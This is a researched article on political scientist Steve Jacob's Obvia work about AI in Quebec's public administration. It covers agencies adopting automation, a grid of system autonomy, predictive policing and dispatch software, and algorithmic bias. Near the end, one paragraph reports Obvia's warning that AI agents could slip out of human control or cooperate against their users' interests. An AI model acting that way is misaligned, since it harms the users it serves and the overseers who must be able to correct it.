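# Steve Jacob's role at Obvia and its research on AI in government

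## Steve Jacob's posts at Obvia and its partners in the Quebec government

Steve Jacob is a professor of political science at Université Laval, in Quebec City, who studies how governments use artificial intelligence (AI). For at least four years he also led, at first jointly, the research network Obvia's work with the Quebec government. He examines how public bodies (ministries, agencies, municipalities and other organisations that deliver public services) come to adopt AI, how much room for judgement their officials keep afterwards, what biases the software brings, and who should oversee it. The Canadian Association of Programs in Public Administration (CAPPA) gave Jacob its 2025 research prize for a body of work that totals thirteen books and 67 peer-reviewed articles, according to CAPPA's *Winner of the 2025 Kenneth Kernaghan Award for Excellence in Research*.

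### What Obvia is

Obvia is the short name of the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology. The name, written OBVIA in older documents, is a play on the French verb *obvier*, to take steps against a foreseeable problem. The network has its offices at Université Laval, and its main funding is a grant from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research-funding agency.

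In *Government Consultation on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Saba and Langlois (2025) date Obvia to 2019 and credit the Quebec government with the initiative. This is the network's own account, since Lyse Langlois is its general director. However, OBVIA's earlier *Rapport annuel 2019-2020* dates its creation to May 2018 and its official launch, by Quebec's chief scientist, to 3 December 2018. At the time of that report, the network brought together nine universities and nine colleges and had just over 200 researchers. By October 2025 it had more than 290.

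Seven thematic groups, which Obvia calls axes, divide up the research:

- ethics, governance and democracy
- sustainable health
- education and empowerment
- Industry 4.0, work and employment
- law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity
- arts, media and cultural diversity
- digital sobriety and socio-ecological transition

Two professors usually lead each axis. A Scientific Committee oversees the axes and sets the network's general direction, and an Executive Committee and the general management make sure the network follows it. Obvia has separate directors for work that spans all the axes, such as research and collaboration with public bodies. Jacob's posts were all of this crosscutting kind.

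### Jacob's posts, in order

In its first years, Obvia had four crosscutting jobs, which it called "functions": research and creation, monitoring and surveys, public deliberation, and public policy ("Politiques publiques"). Jacob headed the public policy function with Daniel Weinstock, a law professor at McGill University, and the post gave him a seat on the Scientific Committee. The function's task was to bring researchers into public consultations and give policymakers scientific and analytical support.

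Its first large client was the Treasury Board Secretariat, the department that oversees the government's spending and administration. From November 2019, the public-policy and deliberation functions worked with Université Laval's Institut Intelligence et données to help the Secretariat draft a strategy for bringing AI into public administration. According to OBVIA, the researchers produced research notes, case studies and recommendations. The deliberation function also helped design a workshop and short videos for managers and staff. Meanwhile, Jacob's function began mapping the AI strategies of governments around the world.

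Jacob was still co-director of "Politiques publiques" in 2022, according to *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique au Québec* (Jacob and Souissi, 2022). In May 2024, *L'IA dans le secteur public* (Jacob and Brousseau, 2024) listed him as scientific director for collaboration with public actors. His title probably changed in 2023. Philip Jackson, until then co-head of research, became scientific director of research that year, according to an Obvia notice about Jackson's departure, and Obvia would probably have changed both titles at the same time.

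Hugo Loiseau, a professor at the Université de Sherbrooke's School of Applied Politics, has since taken over from Jacob. Obvia announced the change in an undated notice that thanked Jacob for a "key role" in shaping its scientific direction. The handover took place between May 2024, when Jacob had the title, and January 2026, when *Pour des villes durables* (Poisson and Loiseau, 2026), a summary of a webinar the directorate held on 19 November 2025, gave it to Loiseau. It most likely came before the webinar, because Loiseau writes in the foreword that "we" decided to hold the event. He also writes that one of the directorate's main mandates is to support public bodies as they integrate AI systems.

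Jacob worked closely with Obvia's ethics axis but did not lead it. In the summer of 2023, he and Sébastien Brousseau ran three workshops in which members of the axis discussed the cases for the 2024 report. Bryn Williams-Jones and Allison Marchildon led the axis from the founding of Obvia until Emmanuelle Marceau and Hazar Haidar succeeded them. Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists Marceau, Haidar and Aliya Affdal as the axis's leads. The 2019–2020 annual report does not list Jacob as a lead of any other axis.

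### The university chair

Jacob also holds Université Laval's Research Chair on Public Administration in the Digital Age, a funded research programme attached to one professor and separate from Obvia. The university and ENAP, Quebec's school of public administration, launched it on 18 November 2020 alongside a sister chair at ENAP on the management of government information. The Treasury Board Secretariat provided one million dollars over five years, according to Université Laval's *Deux nouvelles chaires pour soutenir l'administration publique dans sa transformation numérique* (2020). The chair studies how digital change affects civil servants, the delivery of services and the relationship between the state and the population. Its programme includes field studies, as well as following the research literature and summarising it for practitioners.

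Obvia and the chair shared people, money and subjects, although the division between them is clear on paper. Jacob and Seima Souissi published their study of three Quebec public bodies in the chair's series, and Souissi worked for the chair. But the study was part of a project on algorithmic management and the future of work that Obvia financed and Christian Lévesque, of the business school HEC Montréal, directed. Obvia also helped to choose the three bodies, and Nicolas Martin, who worked for Obvia, put the researchers in touch with them.

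A comparison of government AI strategies also involved both the chair and Obvia. Obvia's *Report on Public Policy Tools in Government AI Strategies Released* lists Jacob as holder of the chair and his co-author, Justin Lawarée, as an Obvia adviser. The "Politiques publiques" function had begun to map this subject before the chair existed. By contrast, Jacob signed the 2024 report, which Obvia published, with his Obvia title and did not mention the chair.

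Obvia takes positions as an institution in its formal submissions, not in these texts. One such submission is *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (2026), a brief to the Quebec Ombudsman, the independent office that handles complaints against public services.

### The municipal climate project

Obvia again gave Jacob a grant, this time to study how Quebec municipalities use AI in responding to climate change. Université Laval described the grant as recent in its article on his 2025 research prize. His partners in the study were the province's environment ministry and the Union des municipalités du Québec, an association of municipalities.

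The first results came out at the November 2025 webinar, which drew 75 people, 39 of them from Quebec municipalities or the regional county bodies that group them. Élise Paichard, a doctoral student in political science at Université Laval, presented an Obvia-funded project on how municipalities use AI to address climate challenges. Poisson and Loiseau do not name the project's leader, but they thank Jacob for his help with the event. The funder, subject and department all match, so this is almost certainly the same project.

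Paichard sorted the uses by purpose and by type of municipality. Cities and suburbs use AI to locate heat islands, reduce energy use in public buildings and warn residents about floods. Rural municipalities use it to find water leaks and detect forest fires. The purposes fall into three main groups (measuring and planning, saving resources, and coping with extreme events), with a fourth for related matters such as air pollution and potholes.

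Three of the examples give an idea of how solid the evidence is:

- In Vernon, British Columbia, cameras have watched for smoke since 2022, and software predicts how a fire will spread and alerts firefighters. On one occasion the alert came 12 minutes before the first emergency call.
- Noisy-le-Grand, near Paris, uses a tool to manage energy in public buildings and hopes to halve consumption by 2030.
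- In Devon and Cornwall, in England, residents scan a code to reach a chatbot that tells them about flood risk at any hour.

The first is a single favourable incident, the second is a target, and the third describes a service with no measured effect. All three are also from outside Quebec. Paichard drew the typology from cases in Canada, France and the United Kingdom, so it shows what a municipality could do with AI, but not how many Quebec municipalities do any of it.

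The speakers at the webinar were wary of treating AI as a cure. They pointed out that the computing behind these tools uses a lot of energy and fresh water, which has to count against any climate gain. They also thought that people tend to underrate a tool's ethical risks when its purpose is good, and recommended that municipalities set rules for a system while still piloting it. They advised small municipalities with few staff to pool the work at county level. There also seems to be a written report, since the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) lists a document under the project's title on its website about floods.

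### Who paid, and whether it matters

| Work | Who carried it out | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the government's AI strategy, from 2019 | Obvia's public-policy and deliberation functions | Treasury Board Secretariat, as a partner-funded mandate |
| Research chair, from 2020 | Jacob, at Université Laval | Treasury Board Secretariat, $1 million over five years |
| Study of three Quebec public bodies, 2022 | Jacob and Souissi, in the chair's series | Obvia, with support from the Fonds de recherche |
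| Report on AI cases in the public sector, 2024 | Jacob and Brousseau, for Obvia | Fonds de recherche and the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology |
| Municipal climate project, first results in 2025 | Jacob, with municipal and ministry partners | Obvia |

Two of these funders have a stake in what the research finds. The Treasury Board Secretariat (Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor) wrote the *Stratégie d'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique 2021-2026*, which set out how the government meant to bring AI into its services. The Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology makes the rules that public bodies must follow when they use AI. Jacob advised the Secretariat on its strategy through Obvia and then, through his chair, studied the administration's digital transformation with the Secretariat's money. At the launch of the two chairs, Éric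 Caire, then the minister responsible for the government's digital transformation, said that the state could count on "two university partners in carrying out its vision", a role at odds with that of an outside examiner.

There are reasons to think the research is independent of the government. Jacob and Souissi state that their analyses are their own and not an official position, and Jacob and Brousseau include a similar disclaimer. All three are academics who answer to their university, whose research ethics committee approved the interview materials for the 2022 study. Most of Obvia's money comes from a research council, and Obvia had an international panel assess the proposals for its first call for projects. The council's money is also government money, but it doesn't come directly from the ministries that buy and regulate the software. No ministry sat on the first permanent steering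 committee, where universities and colleges held six seats and associate members, such as the open-data group Nord Ouvert, held four. For 2024–2028 Obvia gave the chair to Louise Blais, a Canadian diplomat. Saba and Langlois call the network "an independent and informed voice".

These arrangements would make it hard for a ministry to change a finding, and there is no sign that one has tried. They do less to protect the choice of questions. The stated aim of both the 2022 and 2024 reports is to help new AI projects in Quebec's public bodies succeed. That aim is legitimate and close to the mandate Loiseau gives for the directorate, but it assumes that the projects should go ahead. Jacob and Brousseau also deliberately left out cases that had drawn public criticism, including the Dutch algorithm that led officials to accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud and brought down a government.

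Jacob does not avoid such cases. When Université Laval (2025) interviewed him as co-author of a new book on algorithms and the state, he named ignorance of the technology as the greatest risk, and the article used the Dutch affair to illustrate it. He and Lawarée also compared strategies from Canada's federal government, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and found that they did not treat ethical issues systematically. The comparison did not include Quebec, which financed his chair. In the 2022 study, Jacob and Souissi describe what each project does but withhold the names of the three Quebec organisations for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the account with them.

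## How public bodies in Quebec came to use AI

Jacob and Justin Lawarée analysed what governments announce about adopting AI. With Seima Souissi, Jacob interviewed people inside three Quebec public bodies that had adopted it.

### What governments announced

Jacob and Lawarée's 41-page report, which Obvia published in 2022, covers 28 strategies from four countries and the European Union. They found nearly 500 public measures. According to Obvia, the largest categories were measures to develop organisational capacity and measures that use economic means to develop AI. Obvia attributes the number of economic measures to the strategies' focus on industry and to the need for talent.

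A count like this gives a large funding programme and a small committee the same weight, and it can't show whether a government did what it announced. The results also depend on which documents are chosen. In a comparison of 26 European national strategies, van Noordt and colleagues found a strong focus on data and on collaboration with private companies, but few initiatives to improve internal capacity or funding. The two results may be compatible even though they look opposite, because a government can spend heavily on AI and do little for its own offices. Many of the measures Jacob and Lawarée counted were meant for industry, while van Noordt and colleagues were concerned with the barriers to AI inside public administrations.

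The Quebec government first supported AI in industry and research. In its budgets from 2017–2018 to 2019–2020, it announced more than $475 million for AI research, computing power, adoption by businesses, training and the recruitment of foreign researchers. Its strategy for using AI in the public administration followed in June 2021. In it, the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor wrote that public-sector use was only beginning and that several public bodies were still working out what AI could do for them.

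The strategy has nine objectives in three groups. The first group concerns services: dialogue with citizens, support for public bodies and a culture of experimentation. The second covers the skills, usable data and faster purchasing that the administration needs to use AI. The third covers law, ethics and security, and governance. An action plan listed measures for the first two years. The Gouvernement du Québec kept all nine objectives in its key measures for 2024–2026. Those measures drew on requests from public bodies, a report by Quebec's innovation council and practice elsewhere.

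Lawarée and Chanut (2025), in *L'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle dans les organisations publiques*, cite a public register with 168 declared AI initiatives in 65 Quebec public bodies. They add that such numbers are of little help in understanding how AI affects an organisation, and that detailed accounts from the field are still rare.

### Three public bodies that went ahead

Jacob and Souissi wrote one of those accounts as part of Christian Lévesque's wider project. Between 26 January and 20 April 2021, they held 20 interviews of about an hour each with managers, AI developers and employees whose work the software affected. They also read project documents where they could get them. The three public bodies, which they call Alpha, Beta and Delta, differed in sector, technology and progress.

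| | Alpha | Beta | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Processes applications automatically | Transcribes call-centre agents' summaries of requests | Helps citizens find information on a web portal |
| How the project began | Too few staff for a growing number of applications | An innovation unit was exploring uses of AI | A strategic plan to modernise services |
| Stage in early 2021 | In use for about ten years | Pilot finished on 31 January | Developed but not yet in service |
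| Interviews | 8 | 6 | 6 |

At Beta, an agent says certain phrases to start the transcription, then sums up the citizen's request aloud. The citizen can correct the summary, and the agent checks the text before it goes to the relevant department. Delta's assistant would let people explain their situation in a question instead of typing keywords, and offer help to visitors who had opened several pages and seemed lost.

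Alpha is the only one of the three with years of results.

### How Alpha automated its decisions

In the years before Alpha introduced the software, applications rose to about a million a year. Some types had a regulatory deadline of 24 hours. Employees were retiring, and budget limits made it hard to replace them. Outside consultants suggested automating the whole decision for the simpler applications. Alpha started work in 2008 with a Montreal computing research centre and a specialist in natural language processing (software that handles ordinary human language). It later hired another firm to put the tool into production. The team had about ten people.

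Every application goes through the software, which first picks out the types it can handle. It can approve an application without human involvement. An employee processes any application the software doesn't approve and makes the final decision, so nobody receives a refusal from the software alone.

At first, these files reached employees with detailed messages from the system. Employees couldn't always work out why the software had turned an application down, and they trusted its results less. Managers therefore replaced the details with a generic message, and employees now treat these files as if the software had never processed them. The change probably also reduces automation bias, since employees have less of the software's assessment to rely on, but managers didn't make it for that reason.

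The software's automatic approval rate was 4% in the first period and rose to 33% after Alpha upgraded the tool and improved its rules for extracting and interpreting information. By the time of the study, it had reached about 55% of eligible files, or 35% of all applications. So about 64% of applications are of an eligible type, and employees still handle nearly half of those.

In its quality checks, Alpha found an error rate of 0.4% for the software and 1% for employees. Jacob and Souissi point out that the software handles only simple cases, which could explain the gap. A fair comparison would need the employees' error rate on simple cases, which the study doesn't give. Alpha also compared the two by the percentage of decisions it later corrected, which leaves out errors nobody noticed.

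As confidence grew, Alpha checked less. In the first months, staff reviewed one automated file in 10. They now review one in 60. A rough calculation, which is not in Jacob and Souissi's study, shows what this means at one million applications a year:

- The software would decide 350,000 of them.
- About 1,400 of those decisions would contain an error.
- A check of one file in 60 would cover about 5,800 files and meet about 23 of the errors.

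Checking one in 10, as before, would find about 140 errors. The smaller sample can still reveal a doubling of the error rate over a year, but it leaves nearly all the individual errors uncorrected.

Alpha has other ways to find errors. It set up a call centre partly so that applicants could report mistakes. A committee of four, including two employees from the service, reviews the operating data every week, looks for the cause whenever the automation rate falls, and makes sure that the software keeps up with changes in the law. These checks work less well for wrongful approvals, which should make up most of the remaining errors because people redo the refusals. An applicant whose file the software wrongly approved has little reason to call. Employees had worried at the start that the software would accept applications that broke the rules.

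### What Alpha told applicants

Alpha did not officially announce the automation when it began. Its managers assumed that applicants would take offence if a machine made a mistake, and few people knew much about AI at the time. Employees told applicants that someone always checked the applications, although Alpha reviewed only a sample of those the software had approved. Applicants gradually worked out that the process was automated because some answers came back so fast. Alpha stopped hiding the automation some years ago.

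Alpha was slower to change what it said about errors. At the time of the interviews, employees who took calls about a mistake by the software still did not say that the software had made it, to protect the tool's credibility and Alpha's reputation. Some of them were uncomfortable with this and thought Alpha should admit the software's mistakes, since people make mistakes too.

Jacob and Souissi treat Alpha's original silence as a practice that became outdated as standards changed, and conclude that organisations must update their ethical rules as regularly as their software. Several people at Alpha thought the silence had been legitimate ten years earlier. Jacob and Souissi's reading is generous, because the public ignorance of AI that explains why Alpha expected complaints is also a reason to tell people more. Their reading also doesn't cover the practice on errors, which was still going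 on in 2021.

The silence may also have affected what the government knew. In its 2021 strategy, the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor called the COVID-19 chatbot on the Quebec.ca website the first AI project in real service to citizens in Quebec's administration. Alpha's software had been deciding applications for about a decade by then. Perhaps the Secretariat did not count such a tool as AI, or did not know about it.

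### What helped and what got in the way

Jacob and Souissi's main advice is to start from a need rather than a technology. One interviewee compared this to driving from Montreal to Quebec City, which takes only a Toyota Corolla, not a Ferrari. The advice is sensible, but the three cases are weak evidence for it. Only Alpha started from a need. Beta's call centre had not asked for a transcription tool, but the people who tested it came to like it, and Delta's assistant had not yet served anyone.

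The evidence on expertise is stronger, because two of the three bodies had already lost some of it. Most interviewees at Alpha said the tool no longer met all of Alpha's needs, and only one person on the team still understood how it worked. At Delta, the data scientist who had driven the project left before the assistant went into service. Public bodies compete with private companies for these specialists, and some projects depend on a single full-time expert.

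Purchasing was another obstacle. A call for tenders can take months, and several interviewees wanted contracts better suited to AI projects. Quebec's rules already allow a "competitive dialogue", in which a public body discusses its needs with suppliers before they make final offers. Jacob and Souissi also describe newer practices in France, the United States and the United Kingdom, some of which let a public body skip open competition. Skipping it would save time, but public bodies already rely on suppliers they know. Through its agreements with Microsoft for other products, Delta got specialists who advised it on its technical choices and even on ethics, although Microsoft had an interest in the answers.

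Rules on data also shaped the projects. Beta's policy required technology located in Canada, but the AI services it needed then ran only in American data centres. It therefore chose to add AI to an existing call centre that was recording conversations with citizens' consent. Delta used open-source software to keep citizens' data on its own servers. It had also partnered with Obvia to write rules for its later projects, so Obvia was a partner of one of the three bodies it helped choose for the study.

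Employees often feared for their jobs at first. Some at Alpha resented the name "virtual agent" because it put them on the same level as a machine. They came to rely on the tool and called it Bill. Their routines had hardly changed, and the software took work off a short-staffed team.

Beta's pilot was much harder on the people involved. The first version was crude, and agents had to use it on real calls, where it crashed and made conversations longer. They worried about their performance figures and feared that colleagues in other departments would blame them for sending badly written requests. All of them wanted to quit at some point, and one did within days. Managers then relaxed the targets for the number and length of calls and set aside time for testing. One agent hated the tool for up to two months and met its developer almost daily, but ended up not wanting to lose it.

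Jacob and Souissi conclude from this contrast that the more autonomous the software, the less it disturbs routines and the faster staff accept it. This is plausible, but the difference could also be due to time, since Alpha's employees were looking back over ten years and Beta's had just finished a difficult pilot. Staff acceptance is also weak evidence that the software is good for the people it serves. Employees find a fully automatic system easy to accept partly because they rarely see it at work.

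The three bodies reported no job losses. Alpha needed more staff because the volume of work kept growing, and at Delta only one post, a telephone operator's, seemed at risk. The work itself changed more. One interviewee found it more tiring now that the system handled the easy files. At Beta, managers used to listen to five or six calls per agent each month, whereas the new tool analyses every call and reports on details such as whether agents give their names and sound cheerful. Interviewees said that agents did not see this as surveillance for now, but only a handful of agents had tried the tool, so this is weak evidence of how a whole call centre would react.

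### How far the findings reach

Jacob and Souissi accept that three cases don't allow general conclusions, and they call for research on the users of public services. They interviewed no applicants or callers, so their findings on citizens' satisfaction come from staff and from Alpha's own surveys. The three bodies also agreed to take part, and an organisation with a failed project has less reason to do so. Delta had dropped an earlier AI tool because its quality was too low, but Jacob and Souissi say little about it.

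A later study fills some of these gaps. Boudreau (2025), in *Le déploiement des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en administration publique*, examined six Quebec initiatives through about 40 interviews between February 2022 and April 2023. Christian Boudreau, who teaches at ENAP, names all six, so outsiders can check his account:

- the Quebec.ca chatbot
- a voice transcription tool for the City of Laval's 311 information line
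- a Montreal model that estimates how full snow-removal trucks are
- a model that ranks Montreal's roughly 350,000 buildings by fire risk
- models that predict which pupils will drop out, at the Val-des-Cerfs school service centre
- a data platform for the education ministry and school bodies

Boudreau agrees with Jacob and Souissi on the shortage of experts and on the value of involving employees early. Montreal's fire model, for example, had not changed since 2019 because the city's data scientist was too busy with other departments. Boudreau adds the idea of "mutual adjustment", which means that developers have to fit the software to people's work, but people also have to change how they work. Agents on Laval's 311 line spoke more slowly and chose words that the tool would recognize, while developers added terms that it lacked.

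He also shows how much work goes into preparing data. More than twenty civil servants spent three months full-time training the Quebec.ca chatbot. It received over two million questions between June 2020 and October 2021 and was switched off the following month, partly for financial and contractual reasons. For the snow model, employees labelled 60,000 photographs, and the city had to leave out about 15 of its 27 snow dumps because the images were poor. The education ministry needed the consent of 72 school bodies each time it wanted a new set of data.

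The law has also changed since Alpha began. Boudreau notes that a Quebec public body that bases a decision solely on automated processing of personal information must now tell the person concerned and, if asked, explain the reasons. The early practice of not telling people about Alpha would probably break that rule today.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Boudreau found his cases mainly among award winners and candidates, which favours projects their organisations were proud of. Both studies also drew on a small pool of cases. Boudreau identified about a hundred digital initiatives and found AI in only seven, one of which declined to take part. Because the three bodies in Jacob and Souissi's study are anonymous, the two samples could overlap.

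Neither study covers generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Boudreau names this as a limit of his work and notes that such tools enter organisations easily because anyone can use them in ordinary language. Alpha's managers decided what to automate and then spent years measuring the results, whereas an employee can start using a chatbot before any manager has made a decision about it.

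On 21 August 2026, Université Laval (2026) announced an agreement with the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology for a secure environment where public servants and academics can test specific uses of AI before public bodies rely on them. The ministry is to provide $2.1 million over two years, and possibly another $1 million for a third. The expertise will come from the university's Institut intelligence et données, which worked with Obvia on the government's strategy, and not from Obvia. The institute's director, Christian Gagné, said the work would include evaluating real uses of AI and identifying their limits. If the partners publish failures as well as successes, they could supply the evidence that studies of volunteers and award candidates tend to miss.

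## Discretion and bias when software shares an official's decision

Alpha's software approves simple applications by itself, while Beta's only writes a text that an agent then checks. The two arrangements leave officials with different amounts of administrative discretion, the freedom to use professional judgement to choose among permitted decisions. In their 2024 report for Obvia, Jacob and Brousseau sort AI systems by how much discretion passes to the machine and by whom its work serves.

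### A grid of eleven systems

The grid has three columns for a system's direct beneficiary, the party its work serves first, and four rows for its degree of autonomy. Systems for users mostly interact with the people, businesses or other bodies that seek a public service. Systems for employees help with internal work, such as processing files. Systems for organisations analyse problems that a public body is responsible for, or help it set and monitor policy. All eleven systems come from OECD countries.

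| Degree of autonomy | User | Employee | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic | La Bonne Boîte | GoSafe | Chorus |
| 2. Limited autonomy | ABLE | ToxCast | SKALA |
| 3. Semi-autonomous | Surtrac | Corti | Tengai |
| 4. Autonomous | AuroraAI | SSOSA | SSOSA and AuroraAI |

The systems vary widely. La Bonne Boîte shows French job seekers which firms are likely to hire in the next six months. GoSafe is Ireland's network of speed cameras. ToxCast helps the US Environmental Protection Agency choose which chemicals to test further. Surtrac times traffic lights in Pittsburgh. SSOSA is a plan for robots that would maintain offshore wind farms.

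What separates the degrees is mainly who holds discretion:

- **Automatic:** The system follows steps that people fixed in advance. It has no discretion, even if its output looks like a decision.
- **Limited autonomy:** The system learns from examples that people supply, and it analyses or recommends. It has a little discretion because it can find patterns that people had missed, but the user makes the final decision.
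- **Semi-autonomous:** The system adjusts its behaviour as it works. It has moderate to high discretion, while people set its goals, supervise it, correct its errors and make the critical decisions.
- **Autonomous:** The system sets its own priorities and can revise its goals. People monitor it and step in when something exceptional happens.

The degree of autonomy measures a system's freedom, not its importance. Jacob and Brousseau point out that a system holding a whole country's financial data can have almost no autonomy, while one that runs a city's traffic lights has a lot. Alpha's software would probably count as automatic, although it settles about a third of all applications alone. Discretion over those applications has passed from employees to the people who write the rules, not to the software.

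Jacob and Brousseau classify systems more by what they do in practice than by technique. A public body may leave some of a product's functions switched off, and people often use a system differently from how its designers intended. Simple algorithms also raise many of the same legal and ethical concerns as machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following written rules. This approach is sensible for public administration and explains why the grid includes a speed camera.

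The drawback is that the boundaries between degrees of autonomy are unclear, as Jacob and Brousseau accept. Their definitions also combine two separate questions, who makes the decision and whether the system adapts while it works. Surtrac changes traffic lights without human involvement, while Corti advises emergency dispatchers, who make every decision themselves. Both count as semi-autonomous because they react to events in real time. Judged by how much discretion dispatchers keep, Corti belongs with the systems of limited autonomy.

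The columns also have a hard case, which Jacob and Brousseau discuss in a footnote. A large city's chatbot that answers simple questions from citizens replaces a municipal employee, but the citizen benefits directly by getting an answer or a referral to the right department. If a similar chatbot suggests replies to the employee instead, the employee benefits directly and the citizen indirectly. The choice of column therefore depends on who receives the system's work, regardless of who did that work before.

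This gives a clear answer for both chatbots. It also shows a difference that the degrees of autonomy don't always show, since the two chatbots could have the same autonomy even though only one has an employee who can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the citizen. But "beneficiary" is a flattering word, because the grid has no place for people whom a system might harm. The user column also leaves out the city that saves a salary.

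### How the cases were studied

Jacob and Brousseau worked only from public documents, and tried to separate facts from promotion when these came mainly from suppliers or the public bodies themselves. They left out contested systems, so the cases can't show how often such projects go wrong.

Members of Obvia's ethics axis then discussed the cases in three workshops between 15 June and 5 July 2023, one for each type of beneficiary. In each workshop, five to seven experts from fields such as law, bioethics and software engineering discussed four cases in 90 to 120 minutes, or at most half an hour per case. The experts had received descriptions of the systems beforehand but did not observe anyone using them. The concerns they raised are therefore closer to things to check than to evidence of what happened, and Jacob and Brousseau call for deeper analysis before anyone applies the concerns to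 Quebec.

### SKALA and the police

SKALA forecasts where burglaries are likely. The criminal police office of North Rhine-Westphalia, in western Germany, developed it with the University of Konstanz and began a pilot in Duisburg and Cologne in 2015. The office chose burglary because there were many cases and police work can influence the number. In 2018, SKALA became part of routine work in 16 police districts, and its forecasts expanded to include business break-ins and vehicle crime. All the state's district forces were to receive forecasts from the start of 2021, according to Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW*.

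Each week, the system maps the areas where these crimes are most likely over the next seven days. It combines records of past crimes with data on incomes, types of building and transport links, such as a nearby motorway that would make escape easy. The developers started from theories about burglars, for example that they return to places where they have succeeded before. Local crime analysts then rate the forecasts, and the police decide whether to send more patrols or to advise residents on protecting their homes.

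Jacob and Brousseau classify SKALA as having limited autonomy, with the police organisation as its direct beneficiary. People make real judgements after SKALA produces its map and before police act on it. However, an analyst can more easily dismiss an area on the map than notice one that is missing from it.

The evidence that SKALA works is mixed. LKA NRW's *Abschlussbericht SKALA Kurzfassung* (2019), the police office's own summary of the pilot, reports that burglary was up to four times as likely in the forecast areas as in a police district's other residential areas. This suggests the system can pick out riskier areas, but it doesn't show that the police prevented any burglaries there. Burglaries across the state fell from 29,904 in 2018 to 26,857 in 2019, but the number was already falling and many districts did not yet have the forecasts.

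The workshop experts worried that officers might intervene too readily in areas on the map, that residents might feel watched, and that burglars might move elsewhere. They also described a vicious circle in which more policing in an area produces more recorded crime, which leads the system to flag the area again. That risk is probably smaller for burglary than for offences such as drug possession, because victims usually report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. It would grow if the police used SKALA for offences that officers find by stopping people. The experts advised against extending the system to other crimes without first checking that the forecasts were reliable.

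They recommended an impact assessment focused on human rights. Ferris and Lyall (2025), in *Neue Technik alte Ungerechtigkeit*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, go much further and call for a ban on predictive policing. They argue that such systems in Germany and three other countries direct police towards poorer and racialised neighbourhoods, and that people can't challenge a system they don't know about. Statewatch campaigns on these issues, but the point about secrecy is serious for SKALA, because a resident who meets more patrols has received no decision to appeal against.

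It is unclear whether the police still use the system. Ministerium des Innern NRW's *Aktueller Stand beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der nordrhein-westfälischen Polizei* (2025), a report to the state parliament, covers AI for translation, searching case files and detecting fake images, but does not mention SKALA.

### Corti and the emergency dispatcher

Corti, software from a Danish company of the same name, helps dispatchers recognise medical emergencies during a call. SOS Alarm, the publicly owned company that runs Sweden's emergency number, introduced it in 2020. The software turns speech into text, looks for symptoms and other clues, and compares them with patterns from past calls. It then suggests questions to ask and conditions to consider, but the dispatcher decides what to do.

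Jacob and Brousseau report that in a Danish pilot on more than 100,000 calls, Corti recognised 93% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, compared with 73% for dispatchers. Much of their information about Corti comes from the company's website and blog. The pilot compared the software with dispatchers, whereas in Sweden the two work together. Evaluating the Swedish system requires knowing whether dispatchers do better with the software's advice than without it, and how many false alarms come with the extra detections.

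A false alarm can lead to resuscitation that the patient doesn't need. The workshop experts also feared that the software would work less well for callers with an accent or a speech difficulty, since it was first trained on calls in Danish. They found it hard to inspect how the software reached its results, which makes errors hard to spot. They also wanted dispatchers to keep the ability to work without it in case it failed.

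They advised keeping a human in the loop, partly to prevent automation bias, the researchers' term for trusting a decision-support system's suggestions too much. Because the bias is in the person, even an accurate assessment of the software can be a poor guide to the decisions people make with it. The bias also weakens the case for human supervision, because a dispatcher who always accepts the advice adds no protection. Dispatchers may also make the opposite mistake, ignoring a correct alert because they have grown tired of false alarms.

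Rules on blame can lead people to follow the software or to overrule it. If an employer punishes dispatchers more harshly for overruling a correct suggestion than for following a wrong one, following the software is safer for them. The experts wanted clear rules on responsibility for both kinds of error. They also suggested that health professionals record whether they agree with the software and why. A public body could use such records to measure how often its staff overrule the system and how often they are right. But if managers used the records to judge individuals, staff could become more likely to defer to the software.

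### AI agents and the empty row

In 2024, Jacob and Brousseau wrote that no AI system was fully autonomous in practice, and they filled the bottom row of the grid with partly speculative projects. Obvia's 2026 state-of-play report describes AI agents as autonomous systems that can make decisions without regular human supervision. Agents can plan a series of actions and carry it out with tools such as databases. Obvia warns that this increases the risk of people losing control, since an agent that changes settings or sends out information can set off a chain of effects. Several agents together can also pursue conflicting goals or cooperate against their users' interests.

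It isn't obvious where agents belong in the grid. Obvia writes that they pursue goals they define themselves, which would make them autonomous in Jacob and Brousseau's sense, but it also calls them semi-autonomous and refers to goals that people assign to them. Much depends on the permissions a public body grants, since the same agent could draft a letter for an official to approve, or send the letter and update the file. This supports Jacob and Brousseau's decision to classify systems by their use, although a public body would have to reclassify an agent whenever it changed the agent's permissions.

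### More than twenty ways to go wrong

The 2024 report deals with bias case by case. Jacob and Brousseau (2025) make it the main subject of *Quand l'algorithme décide*, a short book for public servants and general readers. The book covers decisions about issues such as welfare, child protection, fraud, school dropout and parole. It lists more than twenty algorithmic biases, meaning systematic distortions in a system's results that can disadvantage some people or groups. It places each bias at the stage where it arises, from defining the problem to collecting data, validating the system and deploying it.

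Four of the biases have fairly settled meanings in research on machine learning, and systems from the 2024 report can illustrate them:

- **Omitted-payoff bias** (*biais d'omission du gain*): The goal that a system optimises leaves out something that matters. Traffic lights that keep most vehicles moving may leave pedestrians or drivers on side streets waiting too long. This usually begins when an organisation defines the problem.
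- **Historical bias:** The data are an accurate record of an unfair past. If police once concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, a forecasting system can learn to send them back.
- **Labelling bias:** The labels on the training examples are wrong or skewed. A system that learns from files marked "fraud" will repeat the mistakes of the officials who marked them.
- **Transfer bias:** An organisation uses a system in a setting it was not built for. Corti's developers first designed it to detect cardiac arrest, and the workshop experts doubted that it would be as reliable for other conditions.

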